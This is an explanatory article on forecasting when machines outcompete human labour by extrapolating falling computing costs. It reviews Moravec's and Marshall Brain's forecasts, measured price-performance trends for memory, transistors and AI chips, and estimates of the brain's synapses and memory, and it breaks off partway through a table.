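# Extrapolating the falling cost of computing to forecast when machines outperform human labour

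## The argument from cheaper computers to cheaper labour

Forecasters can extrapolate the cost of computing to predict when machines will do human work for less than people charge. They plot how much computing a dollar has bought in past years, extend the trend, and find the year when hardware on the scale of a human brain will cost less than a worker. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University and later at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such forecasts in 1974, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 2003 the American writer Marshall Brain used the same reasoning in *Robotic Nation* to predict that robots would take about half the jobs in the United States.

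The inference has five steps:

1. Measure how fast the price of some computing resource has fallen.
2. Extend that trend into the future.
3. Set a brain threshold, the amount of memory or calculation that the forecaster takes to equal one human brain.
4. Find the year of hardware parity, when a stated sum of money buys a machine that meets the threshold.
5. Conclude that from about that year machines will outcompete human workers.

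The trend depends on which resource the forecaster prices and over which years, and extending it assumes that manufacturers will keep finding ways to cut costs at the same pace. The threshold depends on how much computing the forecaster attributes to a nerve cell, and the parity year depends on the price the forecaster picks. These choices produce only a date for a piece of hardware. A claim about labour also requires assumptions about software, robot bodies, running costs and wages, which the price chart doesn't include.

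### Terms and a toy example

A transistor is an electronic switch. Early transistors were separate components; an integrated circuit, or chip, packs many of them onto one piece of silicon, and a modern chip holds billions. RAM is a computer's fast working memory. It consists mostly of DRAM chips and is usually priced in dollars per gigabyte (a billion bytes, each of eight binary digits). The common unit of calculating speed today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts additions and multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. Older forecasts use plain operations per second, or MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where one instruction might add two numbers or store the result. Forecasters often convert between these units as if the conversion were exact, but it is not.

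Forecasters usually take the brain's basic unit to be either the neuron (nerve cell) or the synapse, a connection between two neurons. Many count each synapse as one unit of storage or one switch.

Price-performance is how much of a computing resource one dollar buys. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives the standard definition of exponential growth, in which a quantity is multiplied by a constant factor in each unit of time. If price-performance grows this way, it doubles over a fixed number of years, called the doubling time, and the price of a given amount of computing halves over the same period.

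Suppose a gigabyte of RAM costs $1,000 and the price halves every two years. It will cost $250 after four years, about $31 after ten and about $1 after twenty. On an ordinary chart, the price falls steeply and then looks almost flat, so the drop from $4 to $1 is barely visible. A logarithmic chart shows equal ratios as equal distances, so the drop from $1,000 to $100 takes up as much height as the drop from $10 to $1, and steady halving appears as a straight line. Log-linear extrapolation means fitting a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance against time and extending it.

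Now suppose that a brain needs 1,000 gigabytes and that the forecaster wants that much memory for $1,000. Today it costs $1 million, so the price must fall by a factor of 1,000. In general the wait is

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(required fall in price).

Ten halvings divide a cost by about 1,000, so parity is ten halvings, or twenty years, away. This gap between the last data point and the forecast date is called the forecast horizon. Raising the threshold tenfold, or requiring the machine to be a tenth of the price, would add 3.3 halvings, or a little under seven years.

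Better methods can also lower the cost of a result by letting a programmer reach it with less computation. This improvement is called algorithmic progress, and effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gains from it. The five-step inference, in the form Moravec and Marshall Brain gave it, uses only the price of the physical machine.

### Moravec's moving forecast

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions. He used a PDP-10, then the standard mainframe in AI laboratories, which performed about a million operations per second, far too few for the task. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. To quantify the shortage of computing power, Moravec estimated the switching operations in a brain and compared them with switching in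 circuits. He arrived at roughly a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10.

In 1974 Moravec drew up a chart showing that a transistor cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. The price had fallen a hundredfold per decade, halving about every 18 months. Intel had begun to put a whole computer on a chip, and Moravec estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could wire a million such chips together in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

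The chart appears in print in Moravec (1976), *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, with prices up to that year. A transistor then cost a twentieth of a cent. The price had fallen 200,000-fold since 1950, which was still very close to tenfold every five years. The essay also contains a complete version of the hardware argument. A bulk buyer could assemble a small computer, somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, for $1,000. By Moravec's rough estimate, a million of them would match a person, so hardware equivalent to a brain cost about $1 billion. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by a factor of ten in the five after that, which would bring the cost of human equivalence down to $1 million.

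At the historical rate on Moravec's own chart, a thousandfold fall in cost takes fifteen years. He shortened this to ten because he thought cheap processors were about to reach a mass market, as transistor radios had in the early 1960s, when he saw prices plummet. He later recalled a figure of a few billion dollars for the 1974 plan, which is much more cautious than the million dollars he published in 1976.

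*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), a companion version of the essay, extends the argument to labour. Moravec supposed that software would keep pace with hardware and that sensors and mechanical limbs would match human ones. Another fifteen years of falling prices would then bring a human-equivalent machine into the price range of a pocket calculator. Such machines would work tirelessly and cost far less than people to produce and maintain, and their owners could have them improve their own design. Even if they were only as clever as humans, he wrote, they would have enormous advantages in competition.

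McCarthy was unpersuaded, and in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) he saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful. He also thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. Yet he allowed that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. Their disagreement over what could be done with hardware as powerful as a brain has continued. A computer-vision researcher quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026) spent months designing specialised methods, saw a simple system trained with far more computation overtake them in early 2021, and found the lesson already set out in Moravec's essay.

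The forecast itself kept changing. The table follows the 2004 account by Moravec.

| When he made the forecast | Brain threshold (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, given the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
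| 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The threshold rose because Moravec stopped counting switches and instead compared the retina with computer-vision programs, scaling the result up to the whole brain first by number of neurons and then by volume. The machine became smaller because the funding never came. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an AI Apollo project, and by the mid-1980s he thought even an AI supercomputer was unlikely.

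The expected date slipped by some 46 years between the first forecast and the last, mostly because Moravec came to require a machine that an ordinary buyer could afford. His figures assume that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, raising the computing threshold 100-fold adds ten years, and lowering the price from, say, $3 billion to $1,000, a three-millionfold cut, adds about 32 more. Together the two changes account for 42 of the 46 years, so slower progress in computing than he hoped for explains little of the delay.

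The last revision, in the 1990s, required 100 times as many operations per dollar as the forecast from the mid-1980s, but the date hardly moved because new data had persuaded Moravec that costs were falling faster. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and that by the late 1990s they seemed to be doubling every 12 months. He now expected cheap machines of sufficient power in the 2020s. He chose $1,000 as the target price because human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans.

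His two charts, however, give different growth rates for the decades before 1980. The 1998 figures for whole computers imply a doubling time of two years, compared with 18 months for the transistors in the 1970s chart. Over 30 years, the slower rate gives a factor of about 33,000 and the faster one a factor of a million.

Moravec's predictions about work grew firmer over time. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described four generations of robots, the last of which would arrive between 2030 and 2040 and "could replace human beings in every essential task". According to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he told *Wired* in 1995 that by 2040 people would do no job better than robots. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008, he still held to his figure of 10^14 operations per second. Home computers were then 10,000 times slower,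 and he expected them to close the gap in 20 or 30 years.

### From robots to the jobs debate

Marshall Brain wrote about unemployment, whereas Moravec wrote mostly about robots and the long-term future of intelligence. Brain began *Robotic Nation* with an ordering kiosk at McDonald's, which he saw as the first sign that machines would replace workers in general. He used the price of computing to forecast when this would happen.

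Marshall Brain extrapolated from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He stated it instead as a doubling of processor power every 18 to 24 months, or a factor of 1,000 every 15 to 20 years. As evidence he listed Intel's processors, from the 4004 of 1971, with about 2,300 transistors, to the Pentium 4 of 2000, with 42 million. Memory had grown similarly, from 64 kilobytes of RAM in a typical home machine in 1982 to 128 megabytes in 2002. Moore's law doesn't describe prices, so Brain tracked the home computer, which he expected to keep costing $500 to $1,000 while its power grew.

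He extended the line to predict a machine that performed about 10 trillion operations per second in 2020 and another a thousand times faster in 2040. He put the human brain at one quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, ten times Moravec's highest figure, saying only that this was what people thought. He concluded that by 2040 a $1,000 computer could have the processing power of a brain. His numbers allow an earlier date, since a thousand times 10 trillion is ten quadrillion. If speed doubles every two years, the computer reaches one quadrillion operations per second in about 2033. In the *Robotic Nation FAQ* he gave the range as 2030 to 2040.

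For the job losses he went through the 2000 census, which counted 114 million employees, and marked off the industries in which he expected robots to do nearly everything or a large share of the work:

| Industry | Jobs lost to robots |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 16 million |
| Wholesale and retail | At least 15 million |
| Hotels and restaurants | 10 million |
| Construction | 6 million |
| Transportation | 3 million |

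These come to 50 million, or 44 per cent of the total. He called the estimate conservative and thought it very likely that robots would do more than half of American jobs by about 2050. In the FAQ he expected the change to take only a decade or two once capable robots arrived, too quickly for the economy to create new work for the people displaced.

Quartz, a business news site, described the argument as a common reason for worrying about robots and jobs. In its account, a couple more decades of Moore's law would supply the computing power of a brain, and the robot revolution would follow. Marshall Brain repeated the argument in 2015, in *Why is this happening?*, with the same figures of a quadrillion operations and a $1,000 machine in 2040.

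His date for mass unemployment depended on more than the trend in computing hardware, as he partly acknowledged. Robots could not yet see well enough to clean a bathroom or drive a car. He blamed this partly on slow processors, which he expected Moore's law to fix, and partly on software: "We don't have really good algorithms yet." He predicted significant progress on algorithms within 20 years, but had no trend line to support this. His economic case assumed a humanoid robot that would sell for about $10,000 in 2030, do the work of three employees on six-hour shifts, and pay for itself in four months. That price includes the robot's body as well as its computer, yet he did not expect the price of computing power equal to a human brain's to fall to $1,000 until ten years later.

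## Measuring what a dollar of computing buys

Moravec's two charts gave different doubling times for the same decades because one tracked the price of a transistor and the other tracked the capacity of whole computers. Analysts have measured such trends many times since, and have found doubling times from about one year to more than eight. Much of this variation comes from what they chose to price, which products they included and which year they started from.

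### From a list of prices to a doubling time

To build a price trend, an analyst picks a resource, collects dated prices for products that supply it, and divides the amount each product supplies by its price. The analyst then has to adjust for inflation and for changes in the products.

Most analysts use a consumer price index to convert old prices into the dollars of a single year. This adjustment makes little difference over a few years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, put recent growth in computing per dollar at 49 per cent a year with the adjustment and 45 per cent without it. The choice of index matters more over longer periods, and none is obviously right. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), from Our World in Data, uses consumer prices, which its team chose after a lengthy debate because no price index exists for AI goods in particular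 and consumer prices show what else the money could have bought.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus calculated that between 1850 and 2006 computing became about 7 trillion times cheaper relative to general prices and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to labour. The comparison with labour is more relevant to forecasting automation, because machines compete with workers at the wages of the time.

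Changes in the product are harder to handle. In late 2005 a Dell desktop computer cost $809, of which the Intel processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and a case. Government statisticians estimate how much each feature adds to the price and adjust for it, producing what economists call a hedonic index. The official US index for personal computers fell 29 per cent a year between 1990 and 2004, while the index Nordhaus built from the speed of machines on set tasks fell 58 per cent a year between 1990 and 2002. At those rates, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.4 years and every 1.2 years respectively. Nordhaus gave two reasons for the gap: the official indexes did not measure performance directly, and the parts of a computer that do no computing were getting cheaper more slowly than the rest.

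Once the prices are ready, the analyst fits a straight line to their logarithms:

ln(price-performance) = a + bt

Here t is the year, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. Price-performance grows by e^b − 1 a year and doubles every ln 2 / b years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more computing each year, b is the natural logarithm of 1.49, or 0.40, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.40, or 1.7 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the products of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

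Analysts publish these rates in different forms, which are easy to confuse. If a price falls 36 per cent a year, a dollar buys 1/0.64 times as much a year later, a gain of 56 per cent. Nordhaus quotes the slope b itself as a percentage, so his 64 per cent a year means a dollar buys about 90 per cent more each year. Other analysts give the time for a tenfold improvement, which is about 3.3 doubling times.

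An error in the slope, b, changes the estimated doubling time more when progress is slow. If b is off by 0.05 in either direction, the doubling time changes by about 0.2 years when b is 0.40, but by one to two years when b is 0.16, roughly the rate for RAM after 2010.

Fitting a straight line also means assuming a constant slope. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argues that, over a long enough span, the growth rate rises for every performance measure it examines. Nordhaus let the slope change every ten years and found that it changed considerably.

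### RAM per dollar

RAM is the easiest of the three resources to price, because a gigabyte holds the same amount of data in every year. John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled memory prices going back to 1957. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) and many other charts are based on his list.

In *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, AI Impacts converted McCallum's prices to 2020 dollars and fitted a line to them. From 1957 to 2018 the price of a gigabyte fell 36 per cent a year, so the memory a dollar buys doubled every 1.5 years. From 2010 onwards the price fell only 15 per cent a year, and doubling took about 4.3 years. A thousandfold fall in price takes 15 years at the long-run rate and more than 42 at the later one. A single line fitted to all six decades barely reflects the slowdown, because the many fast years largely determine its slope.

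As a check, AI Impacts took a second set of prices from a chart by Objective Analysis, a market research firm. These fell 33 per cent a year from 1991 to 2019, but only 12 per cent a year from 2010. The two sets agree closely, but AI Impacts could not rule out that both came from the same sources. Older studies ended too early to catch the slowdown. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain in software. They found that RAM per dollar grew "neatly exponentially", increasing tenfold every 4.8 years, or doubling every 1.4 years.

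Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues McCallum's list to 2026, also reflects a particular kind of buyer, because it uses the cheapest retail listings, not adjusted for inflation. A hobbyist might pay those prices, but a company building a data centre buys on contract. The fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip has no public market, so industry analysts can only estimate its price. The series has also drawn its figures from Amazon's price history since mid-2024, a change of source not long before the steep rise that, according to TechSpot, took memory back to 2007 prices.

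Figures for AI chips suggest much slower progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory on Nvidia's data-centre chips, divided by the chip's price, grew by about 9 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every eight years. The chip's price also covers a processor that became much faster, so this is not a memory price in McCallum's sense. It still matters to a forecaster who measures a brain's capacity in gigabytes and plans to run it on such chips.

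Capacity per dollar also leaves out speed. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, RAM access time improved tenfold only every 18.9 years. A machine could therefore reach a brain threshold stated in gigabytes and still read that memory slowly.

### Transistors per dollar

Gordon Moore's original claim was narrower than the law about speed or price that people often quote as Moore's law. In 1965 Moore, then head of research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, was considering the cheapest way to make a circuit. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component.

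In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was lowest when a circuit held about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least another ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, his evidence was a line through five points from 1959 to 1964.

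Moore also predicted that a component in 1970 would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965, which means that the number of components per dollar would double every 1.5 years. Even in the original article, the number of components on a chip was growing faster than the number a dollar could buy. His cost forecast has the same slope as Moravec's chart of transistor prices.

Later writers changed Moore's claim in several ways. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* gives it as a doubling of transistors per unit of area each year, which Moore revised in 1975 to every two years. Nordhaus also describes it as a claim about area, but gives the revised doubling time as 18 months. AI Impacts quotes a wager on the website Long Bets that describes Moore's law as a doubling of "price/performance/value" every 12 to 18 months. A reader who finds "Moore's law" in a forecast therefore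 has to check which quantity is doubling and how fast.

Computing speed and transistor counts have grown at different rates. Nordhaus compared the two for 1982 to 2001 and found that computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate, so a forecaster who used the law to estimate speed would have underestimated it. For the graphics chips that now run most AI, the same method has slightly overestimated how much computing a dollar buys.

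Transistor prices are less well documented than RAM prices. The nearest official figure is the US producer price index for semiconductors, which covers many kinds of chip and adjusts for their quality. Relative to general prices, it fell 50.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 2004 on Nordhaus's logarithmic scale, so what an inflation-adjusted dollar bought doubled every 1.4 years. That is close to Moore's 1965 cost forecast, though a hedonic index of chip prices measures something rather different from a count of components.

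### Operations per dollar before AI chips

Calculation is the resource most forecasters care about and the hardest to measure over a long period, because the tasks keep changing. Nordhaus assembled data on 253 devices, from clerks with pencils to the computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He measured early machines by the time they took to add, later ones by formulas that combine arithmetic speed with features such as memory, and the most recent by scores on standard test programs. To calculate prices, he spread the cost of each machine over its working life, with interest and depreciation, and added an estimate of running costs.

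The cost of a calculation fell slowly until about 1944, when the trend broke sharply as electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. The cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 per cent a year after 1980, so the time it took for a dollar to buy twice as much computing shortened from 1.9 years to 1.1.

The rate of improvement varied widely from decade to decade. Nordhaus's ten-year slopes imply that the computing a dollar buys doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 1955, every 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, and every 11 months from 1985 to 1995. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have projected the slowest rate of the electronic era just before the fastest began. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

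Chaining so many measures together might have introduced errors that accumulated. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. This direct test showed the Dell to be 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion by the chained index. The two figures agree very well over such a span, at least for arithmetic. The choice of measure made more difference over short periods. Two test suites run on the same 30 computers, sold over 11 months in 1998 and 1999, gave improvement rates of 24 and 38 per cent a year. Nordhaus asked the publishers why the rates differed and got no explanation.

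The forecast also depends on the unit used to measure computing. Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's separate list of processor prices. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) reports their results as a tenfold gain every 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar and every 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar, or doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years. If matching a brain requires a thousandfold improvement, the choice of unit moves the date by more than six years. The ratio between MIPS and FLOP/s also varied by a factor of at least 100 across machines.

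According to AI Impacts, much of the data in both the 2001 version of Nordhaus's study and a 2014 series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber came from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Agreement between those studies and Moravec's forecasts is therefore weak evidence that Moravec measured the trend correctly. McCallum's list appears to be more independent, and it gives a similar rate for MIPS.

Supercomputer records can also overstate how quickly computing gets cheaper. Between 1993 and 2008, machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers became ten times faster every 3.7 years, while the performance per dollar of ordinary computers grew much more slowly. Much of the supercomputers' gain probably came from adding processors, which makes a machine more expensive. Nordhaus estimated that an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation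 as a 2004 Dell personal computer.

### AI chips since 2006

Most AI now runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were designed for video games and carry out many calculations at once. Their speed depends on how many bits they use for each number. FP32 means arithmetic on 32-bit floating-point numbers, and FP16 means the faster, less precise 16-bit kind.

In an earlier study, Epoch AI gathered prices and peak speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable machine-learning systems, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories' growing willingness to pay for better chips, and recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years as the best estimate of hardware progress.

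Progress was slower for part of that period. Using prices from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts calculated that the amount of FP32 computing a dollar could buy, at the cheapest prices, was growing at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five. A forecast made in 2017 from only those six years of data would have differed greatly from one based on Epoch's full series.

Del Sozzo and colleagues covered a longer period but only Nvidia's products. They studied 102 data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, using launch prices where they could find them. FP16 speed per dollar grew 40.8 per cent a year, doubling every 2.0 years, and FP32 speed per dollar grew 31.3 per cent a year, doubling every 2.5 years. The FP32 result is almost the same as Epoch's, although the chips and years differ.

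In the same data, raw FP16 speed doubled much faster, every 1.43 years, but launch prices rose 14.8 per cent a year and offset part of the gain. A chart of chip speed alone would therefore have exaggerated how quickly computing was getting cheaper.

In 2026 Epoch AI measured how much performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by the total spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by an estimated 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 36 to 66 per cent), which means it doubled every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

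Growth over those three years was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over the market. Twelve quarterly points are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the growth rate changes midway. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 per cent a year instead of 49, and a doubling time of about two years.

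A longer comparison, over nine years, gives some support to the faster figure. Epoch calculated that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That also implies a doubling time of 1.7 years. But the comparison uses only two chips, and its performance measure includes the output of specialised circuits in the GB300 that the P100 lacked.

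### Why recent measurements disagree

Estimates differ partly because studies select and weight chips differently. The 470-GPU study gave every model the same weight, regardless of sales. The 2026 study weights chips by spending, so its average can jump when buyers switch to a newer product, even if no chip has become cheaper. Tracking only the best chips gives slower growth. In Epoch's earlier data, performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years among the chips that ranked highest on that measure each month. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, whatever its price, and found that performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly than across the whole range.

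The best chip on the market can also offer far more computing per dollar than the average purchase. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. The best chip in Epoch's data offered 3.6 trillion per dollar. With the same doubling time of 1.7 years, starting a forecast from that chip instead of the average purchase moves the date of hardware parity about 2.3 years earlier.

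All three GPU studies use peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications, which programs often fail to reach. A processor has to wait when data arrives from memory too slowly, and on Nvidia's chips peak FP16 speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply data. Bandwidth per dollar rose only about 8 per cent a year, doubling about every nine years. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory has therefore gained far less from cheaper chips than the trends in peak speed imply. Del Sozzo and colleagues preferred peak figures because no single test program exists for chips released across 18 years. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the trend in useful work unmeasured.

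Measured progress in chips can look fast or almost flat depending on how the measure treats number precision. Halving the bits per number usually doubles a chip's speed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described GPUs as improving 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this trend, known as Huang's law, mixes results at precisions from FP16 down to FP4, and they think it implausible that manufacturers can keep cutting bits. Epoch's measure, bit-operations, largely removes this effect, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score.

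Even a trend in FP16 alone includes gains that chipmakers can make only once. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the earlier years. The new circuits, together with the matrix-multiplication units Nvidia added in 2017, raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Speed per dollar in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters to scientists but little to AI companies, doubled only every 14 years on the GPUs with few circuits for it.

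Finally, the price of a chip depends on who is buying it. In Epoch's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's much newer GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. Epoch priced the Nvidia chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but it priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google designs the chip for its own data centres. An outside customer renting a TPU would also pay Google's margin, which these figures omit. The v6e accounted for less than 3 per cent of spending that quarter, so its price hardly affects the average, but a forecaster who started a trend line from it would be assuming that everyone can buy chips at Google's cost.

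None of the prices for AI chips includes electricity or cooling, and Epoch's cover the chip and its card or module but not the server. Nordhaus included running costs, so his rates and the modern ones measure somewhat different things.

The table gives the main results as doubling times. All rows are per dollar except the count of components on a chip.

| Metric | Period | Doubling time (years) | Source |
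|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, cheapest retail price | 1957–2018 | 1.5 | AI Impacts |
| RAM, cheapest retail price | 2010–2018 | 4.3 | AI Impacts |
| Memory on Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Components on a chip at minimum cost | 1959–1964 | 1.0 | Moore |
| Components (forecast) | 1965–1970 | 1.5 | Moore |
| Standard computations per second | 1945–1980 | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
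| Standard computations per second | 1980–2006 | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
| MIPS | 1940s–2000s | 1.7 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| FLOP/s | 1940s–2000s | 2.3 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| FP32 speed, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 | AI Impacts |
| FP32 speed, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| FP32 speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.5 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| FP16 speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
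| Bit-operations per second, average AI chip purchase | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

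## Turning the brain into a hardware target

To get a date from a price trend, a forecaster must decide how much hardware to buy, and estimates of that amount differ far more than the measured doubling times do. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected estimates of the brain's speed ranging from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, the highest for a simulation that tracks single molecules. Moravec's last figure was 10^14, Marshall Brain's was 10^15 and Kurzweil's was roughly 10^16, so even these three forecasters differ by a factor of about 100.

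Forecasters who extrapolate the price of RAM need the brain's memory capacity in bytes, while those who extrapolate the price of processors need its speed in operations per second. Both usually start by counting synapses.

### Neurons and synapses

The most quoted count of neurons, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. Textbooks had long given 100 billion, and many still do. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the current figures and that the true number could be between 61 and 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters to a forecaster, because the top of the range is only 1.6 times the bottom, less than one doubling of price-performance.

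Synapses are harder to count because they are a few ten-thousandths of a millimetre across, visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. A standard neuroscience textbook gives 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. Most forecasters take a number from that range.

Published estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain have extremes that are further apart. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, considered brains with 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. He halved the product because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. The totals range from 1.5 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 synapses, a factor of nearly 140.

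The top of that range is doubtful. Nowinski reached 138 billion neurons by adding the highest published count for each region. The figure of 30,000 synapses per neuron comes from a study of 158 neurons in small blocks of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Most studies put only 10 to 20 billion neurons in the cortex and 50 to 70 billion in the cerebellum, so an average from the cortex may not apply to most of the brain's neurons. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has 1.5 × 10^14 synapses by one estimate.

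### How much memory a synapse holds

To convert synapses to bytes, the forecaster has to decide how much one synapse stores, and neither of the following figures rests on a measurement. *Artificial Stupidity* uses the simplest conversion, one bit per synapse, which gives the brain 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) noted that a synapse can be in several distinguishable states and proposed "lets say one byte's worth", which gives 100 terabytes.

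Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured something close to it. They examined three-dimensional reconstructions of tissue from the adult rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. In a few places, the output fibre of one neuron formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair had the same history of signals, so they should match if experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely.

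The synapses in each pair matched closely. Bartol and colleagues compared the volumes of the small bulbs that carry the synapses, because volume correlates strongly with synaptic strength. Across 17 pairs, the typical standard deviation within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the mean. The largest bulbs were about 60 times the size of the smallest, and given the variation within pairs, an observer could distinguish about 26 sizes across that range. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, a synapse could store 4.7 bits.

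The estimate depends on a small sample from one region of the rat brain. It may be too low, because errors in measuring the bulbs could hide finer steps in size. But it also overstates capacity, because 26 sizes carry 4.7 bits only if all of them are equally common, and small synapses far outnumbered large ones in this tissue. Estimates from other studies that Carlsmith cites range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse.

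A microscope may also distinguish more synaptic states than a brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the general point that its calculation of capacity from the number of possible states gives an upper bound. An ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach that bound, but a working network has to retrieve the information through noisy spikes. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse responds to only one incoming spike in ten, averaging its response to a precision of 8.3 per cent takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second.

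A list of strengths also leaves out the wiring. Nowinski calculated that recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and at which of their terminals, takes 14 bytes. For 10^14 synapses, the possible memory thresholds are therefore:

| Content per synapse | Total memory |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 12.5 terabytes |
| 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes |
| 1 byte | 100 terabytes |
| 14 bytes (wiring only) | 1,400 terabytes |

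The last figure is 112 times the first, a gap of 6.8 doublings. That gap moves the date of hardware parity by ten years at the long-run doubling time for RAM of 1.5 years, and by 29 years at the post-2010 doubling time of 4.3 years. A machine that does the brain's work by a different method might not need the wiring list. Artificial neural networks mostly avoid it because their connections follow a regular pattern.

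### Synapses times firing rate

To estimate speed, most forecasters count signals. A neuron that fires sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, and each synapse then raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell. The number of synapses, multiplied by the average number of spikes per second, gives the number of these events per second, and the forecaster assigns some amount of computation to each. Carlsmith reports several estimates of this kind:

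| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
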